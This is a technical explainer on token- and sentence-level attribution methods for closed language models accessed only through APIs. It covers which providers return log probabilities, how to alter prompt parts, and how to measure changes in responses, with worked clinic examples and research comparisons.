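# Token-level attribution for closed language models accessed only through an API

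## What attribution asks, and what a closed API lets you see

Prompt attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The methods divide the model's input text into parts, such as words, sentences or whole documents, and give each part an attribution score that measures how much it affected a particular response. Developers use the scores, for example, to trace a wrong answer to the document that led to it, or to check whether a sentence planted in a web page changed what the model did.

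Attribution is harder when the model is closed. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models' weights (the numbers set during training) on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and gets text back. Customers cannot inspect the model's internals, so they can only change the input and observe the output. How well this works depends a good deal on what the API returns besides the text.

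### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and the application developer's instructions. The model uses the prompt to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position.

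A setting called temperature controls the conversion. If token i has the raw score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, their probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the more likely one. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. This makes attribution harder, because when a response changes after an edit to the prompt, the change may be due to chance.

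APIs that report probabilities report their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or logprobs. A token that is certain has a log probability of 0, and less likely tokens have negative values. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

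log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term depends on the prompt and also on all the response tokens that came before it.

Attribution takes a prompt and the response a model produced from it, and gives each part of the prompt a score. Suppose a prompt contains a notice that a clinic closes at 6 pm on Fridays, an instruction to answer briefly, and a question about Friday's closing time. The model responds "6 pm", giving the tokens "6" and "pm" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, so the log probability of the response is −0.33. If deleting the notice changes the two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.90, the log probability falls to −3.10. The difference, 2.77, is one possible score for the notice, and means that the notice made this response 16 times as likely. The prompt without the notice is an altered prompt, meaning one with some parts removed, masked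 or replaced. Nearly every method for closed models compares altered prompts with the original.

### Three questions under one name

People use "attribution" for at least three different inquiries, and an answer to one can be badly wrong as an answer to another.

Contributive attribution identifies the parts of the prompt that caused the model to respond as it did, while corroborative attribution identifies the parts a reader would accept as evidence that the response is true. If the clinic prompt also contained a leaflet with the same opening hours, the leaflet would corroborate "6 pm" as well as the notice does, even if it had no effect on the response. The instruction to answer briefly contributed to the response, since without it the model might have written a full sentence, but it is not evidence of when the clinic closes. A citation under a chatbot's answer is normally corroborative,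 so it can be accurate even if the cited passage had no influence on the answer.

Training-data attribution traces an output to the documents the model learned from. If the prompt had contained no opening hours and the model had still produced "6 pm", the explanation might lie in a web page in the training data. Finding that page would normally require the training data and extensive access to the model, and a customer of a closed API has neither.

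From here on, "attribution" means contributive attribution. ContextCite, a well-known method for this, fits a simple model to the results of many altered prompts.

### Why methods that look inside are out of reach

An open model allows more direct methods. Gradient methods compute how fast the log probability of the response would change if the numerical representation of each prompt token changed by a tiny amount. This requires the network's weights, because the calculation runs backwards through the whole network. Attention methods use the intermediate values that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. A commercial API returns neither gradients nor intermediate values. A user also cannot estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and sending it again, because the API accepts text, and the smallest possible change to a text is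 a whole character or token.

### Levels of access

The fullest access gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. An O'Reilly article on the limits of model APIs points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, has this access. Some closed APIs return only the log probabilities of each generated token and a few likely alternatives at the same position, commonly up to 20.

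With text-only access, the API returns the generated text but no probabilities. A user can still estimate the probability of a short answer such as "yes" by sending the same prompt 100 times and counting how often that answer appears. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Counting doesn't work well for longer responses because exact repeats are rare. If each token in a 50-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.5%, and 100 repetitions would more likely than not contain no exact copy of it. The user must instead measure how similar the new responses are to the original.

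### Scoring a fixed response

For attribution, whether an API can score a fixed response matters more than how many alternatives it lists. Scoring a fixed response means getting the probability that the model assigns to an already written response under a different prompt. The clinic example relied on this to compare the probability of "6 pm" with and without the notice in the prompt.

With the response held constant, the calculation samples no tokens, so its result hardly varies by chance and one request per altered prompt is enough. It also detects effects too small to change the text. If removing a sentence lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the model will still produce that token at a temperature near zero. Comparing the two texts will show no effect, although the token's log probability has fallen by 0.29.

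Log probabilities for newly generated tokens can't replace log probabilities for the original response, because the model may respond differently to the altered prompt. Without the notice, it may respond "I don't have the clinic's hours", and an API that returns log probabilities will then return them for "I", "don't" and so on. The list of alternatives helps only at the first position. If "6" appears there, the user learns how probable it was as an opening under the altered prompt. At the second position the probabilities are already conditional on "I", so a value listed for "pm" would describe how likely "pm" is after "I". In general, the comparison holds only up to and including the first token where the two responses differ.

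One useful exception is a response that consists of a single token, such as a category label. The list of alternatives at the first position then gives the required number, provided that the label is on the list. If the label is missing, its probability is at most that of the last entry. For example, if the label had a probability of 0.8 under the original prompt, and under the altered prompt it is missing from a list of 20 whose last entry has a probability of 0.001, its log probability has fallen by at least 6.68.

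The same method would work on a longer response, one token at a time, if the API let the user write the beginning of the model's response, which is called prefilling. The user would supply the first token of the old response and look up the second among the alternatives, then supply the first two and look up the third, and so on. Each altered prompt would take as many requests as the response has tokens, and the same model would have to offer both prefilling and log probabilities. According to O'Reilly, developers usually cannot prefill through a commercial API. Anthropic allowed it until its Claude 4.6 models.

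Fixed-response scoring was once available for some of OpenAI's models. CAPPr, a software library for classification, has a function that returns the log probability of each token in a user-supplied completion, given a prompt. Its documentation limits the OpenAI version to models on the company's older text-completion interface, except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For the newer Responses interface, according to OpenAI's reference, the relevant option includes log probabilities "with assistant messages", meaning the text the model generates.

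### What the providers return

Whether OpenAI's models return log probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate text the model generates before it responds. OpenAI's undated guide *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability options from any request in which the effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and the instruction implies that these three return log probabilities when reasoning is off, though the guide does not say so explicitly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states in its entry for GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3 that the model supports neither log probabilities nor custom temperatures. It is unclear whether the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol return log probabilities, and a single test request is the quickest way to find out.

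If reasoning is switched off to obtain the numbers, the scores explain what the model does without reasoning, which may not be what it did when it produced the response under investigation.

Reports conflict on whether the preceding GPT-5 generation provides log probabilities. According to O'Reilly, OpenAI provides none for GPT-5 models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since the first one, o1-preview. This seems right for the original GPT-5 but too broad for its successors. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got log probabilities for the generated tokens from all of them. Log probabilities for alternative tokens were less reliable. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, but the other three models gave a server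 error when users requested two or more. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. We would trust a test of the exact model and settings over any general statement about a model family.

OpenAI also sells a service that comes closer to fixed-response scoring, for a narrow class of responses. The Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a service for questions with bounded answers. The developer defines the question and the permitted answers in advance. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) explains that the service can return the probability that a condition holds (for example, 0.92 that a photographed product is damaged), a choice among fixed options with a probability attached, or a position on a scale, computed as the probability-weighted average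 of the levels. A user can change the input, repeat the question and see how far the probability moves, without comparing texts. But the scores explain decisions by Luna and cannot explain a paragraph written by Astra. Asking Luna whether a paragraph would be a likely response to a prompt returns Luna's estimate, not the probability that Astra would generate that paragraph.

Google expanded access to log probabilities, then reduced it within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In 2026 developers found that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both then in preview, had begun to fail. One developer posted the error message in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* It said that the model did not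 support the feature, which had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. This reply, from someone whose position is not shown, is weaker evidence than documentation, but it agrees with the error message.

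It is less clear whether the older Gemini 2.5 still returns log probabilities. One developer in the earlier thread reported that it had stopped too, but J_Kvt later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. O'Reilly's statement that Google provides the top 20 can therefore hold only for the older models. The interface also matters. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the older one's fields for requesting log probabilities.

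According to O'Reilly, Anthropic has never provided log probabilities. The claim is secondhand but unqualified, and the article is recent enough to discuss the Claude 4.6 models.

The table gives the position as of December 5, 2026. Every log-probability option in it for a closed model covers generated tokens only.

| Provider and model | Returned besides text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Unconfirmed | Option listed in the general API reference (OpenAI) |
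| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | No log probabilities | Official changelog, September 3, 2026 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Sol | No log probabilities | Follows from the official guide (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Log probabilities of generated tokens, with reasoning off | Implied by the official guide (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API | Probabilities for answers fixed in advance, in place of text | Press report (TuttoTech) |
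| Anthropic: Claude models | No log probabilities | Trade article (O'Reilly) |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | None |
| Google: Gemini 3.x | No log probabilities | Forum reply (J_Kvt) |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Log probabilities of generated tokens and top alternatives, on Vertex AI | Announcement (Dong) and user report (J_Kvt) |
| TypeSafe: Jev; Cloudflare: Clef | Probabilities, choices or scores for set questions, in place of text | Press report (TuttoTech) |
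| Any open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Trade article (O'Reilly) |

The providers have said little about why they withhold log probabilities. Neither OpenAI's changelog entry for Astra nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. The usual guess is that they want to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. O'Reilly sets out the argument that log probabilities carry more information per example than text alone, so a competitor without them needs longer to copy a model. The same article calls the withholding a policy choice, since the model computes the numbers anyway. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives distillation as the company's reason for protecting its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI may well withhold log probabilities for the same reason, but that is an inference.

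A forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* conjectured that OpenAI had been computing the published log probabilities in a separate step, to hide special tokens and mask the values of unlikely ones. Nothing in the thread confirms this. If it is true, even the log probabilities that an API does return are an edited version of the model's own.

Access can also end without warning, as it did for the Gemini developers. Anyone who computes attributions from log probabilities should store the raw values with the model version, settings and date, because they may not be able to request them again.

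## Choosing the parts of the prompt and how to alter them

To produce an attribution, one first has to divide the prompt into parts and decide what to replace each removed part with. Both choices affect the scores.

### Tokens, words or sentences

The model's own tokens seem the natural parts to alter because they are the units it reads, but the user of a closed model may not know where each one begins and ends. PIZZA, an open-source attribution tool from the AI interpretability company Leap, works through APIs and divides the prompt with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an old open model, as a substitute. In Leap's worked example, this splits "pencils" into "pen", "cil" and "s", each with a score of 0.09. A closed model may split the word elsewhere or keep it whole, in which case the three scores are for pieces the model never processed.

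How the prompt is split may also affect the scores. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, scored prompts token by token for several small open models. The word "Sentence" scored lower with GPT-Neo, whose tokenizer cuts it in two, than with models that keep it whole. The models also differ in other ways, so the split may not be the cause.

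Many methods therefore score larger parts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, which divides the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It finds phrases with a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. A group of dependent words becomes a phrase if it has at most ten words, and MExGen divides longer groups again. A second pass rejoins fragments such as "to" and "the store". If the prompt contains several retrieved documents, each document can be a part.

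Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners and found that 56% preferred to also see scores for smaller parts of the important sentences, while 44% preferred sentence scores alone. This difference could be due to chance.

Scores for single words or tokens are still useful when one short item, usually a name, number or negation, carries information that its neighbours do not. A high score for the whole sentence "The tenant did not pay" doesn't show whether the response depended on the word "not". *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a request for legal advice in which the response was sensitive to the person's name, although the name had no bearing on the case. A score for the whole sentence would have mixed the name's effect with the effects of the other words.

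Some parts get no score because the user keeps them in every altered prompt. MExGen can exclude punctuation and template text, such as the label "Context:", from scoring, and its question-answering experiments also keep the question fixed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) likewise keeps the query fixed in tasks that pair a query with a document, because the query specifies what the model should do with the document. The user already knows that removing the question would produce a completely different response.

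But keeping instructions fixed can hide the cause of a problem. Leap gave GPT-3.5 a puzzle in which Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and John then enters the room. The prompt asked what John thinks is in the box and ended with "Answer in 1 word". The model got it wrong. The words of that instruction scored up to 0.31, well above the label's 0.09, and the response improved when Leap changed the instruction. If Leap had kept the instruction in every altered prompt, the scores could not have shown its effect. It seems best to keep fixed only the parts that nobody suspects of causing the problem.

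### Four ways to alter a part

The user can delete a part of the prompt, replace it with a placeholder, swap it for something similar, or have a language model fill the gap in several ways and average the results. These methods measure different effects. Consider again the clinic's notice, "The clinic closes at 6 pm on Fridays", followed by a question about Friday's closing time. The response "6 pm" has a probability of 0.72. The table shows the scores each method might give when only the "6" changes. Each score is the fall in the log probability of "6 pm", and the probabilities for the altered prompts are invented.

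| Alteration | Notice in the altered prompt | Question it answers | Probability of "6 pm" | Score for "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The clinic closes at pm on Fridays | What if the hour were absent? | 0.12 | 1.79 |
| Placeholder | The clinic closes at ____ pm on Fridays | What if the hour were visibly missing? | 0.02 | 3.58 |
| Near neighbour | The clinic closes at 7 pm on Fridays | What if the notice gave a different hour? | 0.001 | 6.58 |
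| Fill and average | 5, 6, 7 and 8 in turn | What if the hour could be any that fits the sentence? | 0.22 | 1.20 |

In the last row, a language model assigns the hours 5, 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, based on how well each fits the gap. The probability of the response "6 pm" stays at 0.72 when the gap is filled with 6 and falls to 0.001 otherwise, so the average is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.22. The score is low because the filling model often chooses the original hour.

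All four scores are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the hour with a near neighbour is the best test of whether the response follows the hour stated in the notice, while deleting it comes closer to measuring the effect of stating an hour at all. Scores from different alterations therefore don't belong in the same ranking.

A near neighbour is usually a token whose embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, is close to that of the original. PIZZA offers this option, again using GPT-2 because closed models do not reveal their embeddings. DBSA, the method of Rauba and colleagues, also swaps tokens for near neighbours. The swaps need checking before anyone relies on them. If "closes" is replaced with "shuts", the response will stay the same however much the model relied on the word. Opposites such as "open" and "closed" can also be neighbours, because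 they occur in similar contexts.

Some models learn a special mask token in training, but a user of a closed model's API can normally insert only ordinary text as a placeholder, such as a typed blank. A chat model may comment on the blank. For example, if a blank replaces the hour in a notice, the model may respond that the hour is missing.

### Lost information or broken text

Deleting the hour from a sentence can leave "The clinic closes at pm on Fridays", which is also ungrammatical. If the response changes, the cause may be the missing hour or the odd wording. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from.

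Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) raised this objection for language models in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. One of their examples is the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma appeared to matter a good deal. Replacing it with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

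Their remedy, input marginalization, is the fill-and-average method. BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, supplies possible fillings and a likelihood for each. The method then averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by those likelihoods. The filling "not" would cut the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives it a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001. Across 500 reviews, the average score of words that people had labelled neutral was 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the older one.

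Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what caused confidence to fall. The problem, in their view, is that training has not taught the model how to respond to such inputs. Its response depends on accidents such as the random numbers it started from, while readers expect an attribution to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. They imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for a token that never appeared in its training for the task. They recommend adding altered inputs to the training data, which a customer of a closed API cannot do.

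Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested input marginalization again and found no evidence that it beats plain deletion. They traced the earlier result to how Kim and colleagues had checked their scores, which was to replace the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions. This favours a method that also uses BERT. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, input marginalization came last of four methods on both datasets and deletion came first. That test is biased towards deletion, so they also used tests with neither bias. In one of these, they removed the top-scoring words from the training data, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Only one of the six comparisons showed a clear difference, and it favoured deletion.

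They give two reasons. The first is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The second is that input marginalization gives predictable words scores near zero. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT is nearly certain of "hot" from the other words, so it fills the gap with "hot" and the score is close to zero. The score stayed close to zero even after they randomized part of the classifier. This problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time in their datasets. A score near zero correctly shows that "hot" adds little to what the other words already imply, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

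LIME, a method that fits a simple model to many altered versions of a text, removes many words at once, about half on average, and this lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT improved LIME's scores slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though the scores agreed no better with the words people had highlighted.

The classifiers in that study were built on BERT. Chat models predict the next token and have no training in filling gaps, so they may react differently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, on sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, which resembles a chat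 model, the results were:

| Alteration | Altered sentences out of distribution |
|---|---|
| Words erased | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–99.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% |
| Replacements written by a language model | 1–11% |

The ranges cover three methods of choosing which words to alter. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, no alteration exceeded 2.3%. The experiment measures how unusual the text is for the model, not how wrong the scores are. The replacements were also meant to reverse the model's prediction, so they would not serve as neutral substitutes.

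Whether a placeholder or deletion is less disruptive also seems to depend on the kind of model. Hase and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of the tokens from inputs to BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, and accuracy generally fell less with a mask token than with deletion. Those models saw mask tokens throughout their original training. Instruction-tuned Gemma was not trained this way, and deletion disrupted it less than a placeholder did. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless replaces words with a mask token and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution effects. The Gemma results cast doubt on that claim as a general rule.

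Placeholders can also push the response in one direction, which Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They replaced words in medical exam questions with the made-up string "UNKWORDS" and examined the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each answer on intact and altered prompts. If removal were neutral, these proportions would stay about the same. They report that the bias grows with the share of the input removed. Their correction adjusts the raw scores behind the answers, so it requires more than text access. Measuring the bias requires only the answers, so a user with text-only access could do it on a set of multiple-choice prompts before choosing a placeholder.

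*Noiser* (2025) adds small amounts of noise to token embeddings instead of replacing tokens, but an API does not accept embeddings as input. An API does allow filling the gaps with a language model, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT and saw no measurable benefit over using an empty string.

These studies used open models, most of them small, so it is uncertain how today's closed models react to broken text. Deleting whole sentences is a reasonable default, since the remaining text is usually grammatical. For single words, it is safer to try two alterations, such as deletion and a sensible replacement, and to distrust any score that is high under only one.

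### Letting a token take any value

Shilpika and colleagues carry the averaging idea to its limit. They let the token at a position take any value in the model's vocabulary, and they take the weights from the model under study. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position i is

A(i) = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

The numerator is the probability of the response under the original prompt. The denominator is an average over every token v in the vocabulary:

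P(r | p with token i unknown) = Σᵥ P(r | p with v at position i) × w(v)

The weight w(v) is the probability that v would stand at position i, given the rest of the prompt. A chat model doesn't provide this directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, supplies it:

w(v) ∝ P(v | text before i) × P(text after i | text before i, then v)

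The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to one. In the clinic's notice, "noon" is a likely continuation of "The clinic closes at", so the first factor is fairly large. But "pm on Fridays" is an unlikely continuation of "closes at noon", so the second factor is tiny and "noon" gets almost no weight.

A negative score means the response would have been more probable, on average, with some other token in that position. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled response to one prompt that began with the label "Passage", and the second half of the label, "age", had a negative score. The model preferred "entence" there, and when the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the response became coherent.

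The method has no settings to tune, and in tests on six small models it usually did better than five other attribution methods or came close to the best. The tests used only seven prompts, and the largest model had about 1.7 billion parameters. The method also shares a limitation with input marginalization. Tokens that are easy to guess from the rest of the prompt mostly scored near zero, so "hot" in "hot air balloons" would probably score low with this method too.

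Closed APIs return at most the log probabilities of generated tokens, so they cannot supply the numbers this method needs. The first term in the average requires scoring a fixed response, and the weights require the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens. Even with full access, the method needs a separate calculation for every vocabulary entry at every position.

A rough substitute is to use an open model to generate a few fillings, send each one to the closed model and average the changes in the responses. Ten fillings may be enough, since Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top ten covered 81% to 92% of the probability on average. The weights in this average reflect the open model's probabilities, which may differ from the closed model's.

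### From large parts to small ones

A long prompt may have thousands of words, most of them irrelevant to the response. Coarse-to-fine methods score large parts first and divide only the high-scoring ones, which saves many requests.

MExGen first scores whole sentences. In its summarization experiments, it rescaled these scores to lie between −1 and 1 and selected sentences whose absolute score exceeded a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. It divided at most three of them into phrases, then recomputed the scores, keeping the other sentences whole. For question answering, it divided only the top-scoring sentence, this time into words.

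PIZZA's version, hierarchical perturbation, starts with large overlapping chunks of the prompt. It alters each one, splits those that score above a threshold into smaller chunks, and repeats the process on those. The default threshold is the mid-range, halfway between the lowest and highest scores.

Both methods assume that a part with a low score contains nothing important, which is wrong when effects inside the part cancel. Suppose the clinic prompt also contains an email saying "Friday closing was 5 pm last year and is 6 pm now". The mention of 5 pm makes the response "6 pm" less likely, and the mention of 6 pm makes it more likely. If their separate scores are −0.9 and 1.0 and the effects simply add up, the whole email scores 0.1. If the notice scores 2.0, the mid-range is 1.05, so the method splits the notice but not the email. Ignoring the sign of the scores, as MExGen does, would help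 with a sentence that has a large negative score, but not with this email, because its score is close to zero.

Repetition causes the same failure. If the notice and a leaflet both give the closing time, deleting either one leaves the other, so both may score close to zero even though the response depends on at least one of them. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several parts differs from the sum of their separate effects.

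A part can also fall below the threshold because another part scores much higher. If the highest-scoring document scores 6 and the lowest scores 0, the mid-range threshold is 3, and a document that scores 2.5 because of a single "not" is not split.

A lower threshold reduces the risk but requires more requests. It is also sensible to split any passage that contains a relevant name, number or negation, whatever its score, and, when passages repeat each other, to delete them both separately and together.

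## Measuring how much the response changed

After sending an altered prompt to the model, the user has to express the change in the response as a number. A response measure is a rule for doing this, such as computing the similarity between the new response and the original. No measure handles every case well, because a response can be reworded without changing its meaning, while changing a single word can reverse it. Responses also vary by chance, so the user has to work out how much of the change came from altering the prompt.

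### The log probability of the original response

If the API can score a fixed response, the usual measure is the mean log probability of the original response under the altered prompt. For an original response y of n tokens and an altered prompt x′,

L(x′) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the clinic example, deleting the notice lowers the mean log probability of "6 pm" from −0.16 to −1.55. The drop of 1.39 is half the earlier score of 2.77 because the response has two tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the mean to compare responses of different lengths. For a single response, using the mean instead of the sum doesn't change the ranking of the parts.

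This measure's main weakness is that it depends on the response's exact wording. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, one of which states a crucial fact. Deleting the source of that fact lowers that token's log probability by 3. Deleting the instruction "write formally" lowers every token's log probability by 0.05, or 5 in total. The style instruction then outranks the source of the fact. A user who wants to know why the response stated the fact should add up the log probabilities of only the tokens that state it.

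Some APIs for open models do support this kind of scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used one from IBM to test Granite-3.3. They requested no new tokens, only the log probabilities of the input, which can include an existing response.

### Comparing the new text with the old

With text-only access, the user generates a new response y′ from the altered prompt and compares it with y. Four common measures use a second, smaller model for the comparison.

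**Cosine similarity of embeddings.** An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, u for y and v for y′. The similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Paraphrasing a response changes the score little, but a small change that reverses the meaning may also barely affect it. "The tenant must pay the deposit" and "The tenant must not pay the deposit" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be very close.

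**BERTScore.** A model such as BERT produces a separate embedding for each token, which also reflects the words around it. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other response. If eᵢ are the embeddings of the n tokens in y and e′ⱼ those of the n′ tokens in y′, then

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, e′ⱼ)

P = (1/n′) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(eᵢ, e′ⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

R falls when the new response leaves something out, and P falls when it adds something. But an added "not" lowers P only slightly, because it is one token among many. Suppose the original response has 20 tokens, each with a best match of 0.98 in the new one, and the added "not" has a best match of 0.50. R is then 0.98 and P is about 0.96. The BERTScore is about 0.97, and a harmless paraphrase could easily score lower.

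**BARTScore.** This measure applies the log-probability formula with the new response in place of the prompt and a second model in place of the closed one:

BARTScore = (1/n) Σₜ log q(yₜ | y′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is a probability from the second model, often BART, an open model that generates one text from another. The score is high if the second model could easily produce the original response from the new one. It detects additions poorly, because a new response that repeats the original and then adds a false sentence still contains everything needed to reproduce the original. BARTScore is the second model's log probability, so it cannot stand in for the closed model's.

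**Entailment.** A language-inference model estimates the probability that one text follows logically from another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ask it how likely the new response is to follow from the original, and how likely the original is to follow from the new one. They combine the two probabilities, a and b, and convert the result to log-odds:

p = √(ab), entailment score = log [p / (1 − p)]

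Checking whether each response follows from the other can catch changes that a check in one direction misses. Suppose the original response is "The clinic closes at 6 pm on Fridays" and the new one is "The clinic closes in the evening on Fridays". The new response follows from the original, say with a = 0.95, but the original doesn't follow from the new one, so b might be 0.05. Using only a gives a score of 2.94, as if nothing had changed, while using both gives −1.28.

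Entailment is well suited to detecting an added or removed "not", but it ignores tone and format. It also gives low scores to both contradictions and irrelevant responses, so it doesn't show whether the model changed its answer or changed the subject. In a long response, one altered sentence can lower the score sharply even if the rest is unchanged.

The user can test a measure on a few hand-written responses before relying on it. One should be a paraphrase of the original, and the others should each contain an error, such as a missing "not" or a different number. If the measure rates a response with an error as closer to the original than the paraphrase is, it is unsuitable for that task.

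### Counting a particular answer

Often the user cares about one feature of the response, such as whether it recommends a refund. The user can then sample m responses to each version of the prompt and compute the share k/m, where k is the number of responses with the feature. A part's score is the change in that share when the part is altered. If 72 of 100 responses to the original prompt say "6 pm" and 15 of 100 say so when the notice is removed, the notice scores 0.57.

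This score is easy to interpret, and a single "not" can change whether a response counts. The user needs a rule for which responses count, such as a phrase search or a second model's judgment. The share doesn't capture anything else about the responses. If "6 pm" becomes less common, the share alone doesn't show whether the model gave another time or declined to answer, so counting those responses separately is useful. The method also requires many responses, as the calculation below shows.

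### How well the measures agree

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, works with any of these measures except the share. They compared the resulting scores on two small open models for which they could compute log probabilities. DistilBART (306 million parameters) summarized 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large (770 million) answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset. They also included SUMM, which is closely related to BARTScore and based on code in the SHAP software library.

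The table shows how closely the scores from each text-only measure matched the scores from log probability. The figures are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. C-LIME and L-SHAP are two ways of calculating attribution scores.

| Text-only measure | Summaries, C-LIME | Summaries, L-SHAP | Questions, C-LIME | Questions, L-SHAP |
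|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

BERTScore comes first or ties for first in every column, so it is the best text-only substitute for log probability in this comparison. But its lead over embedding similarity is tiny, and all five measures perform about equally well on questions. BARTScore and SUMM do worst on summaries, even though they use DistilBART as the second model. Using the same model again evidently doesn't recover the probabilities it gave when reading the original article.

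None of the correlations is high. One likely reason is that the experiments generated a single response per prompt and always chose the most probable token. Removing an unimportant part of the prompt often leaves such a response unchanged, even though its log probability changes slightly. The text-only measures give every such part a score of zero, so they cannot rank these parts against each other.

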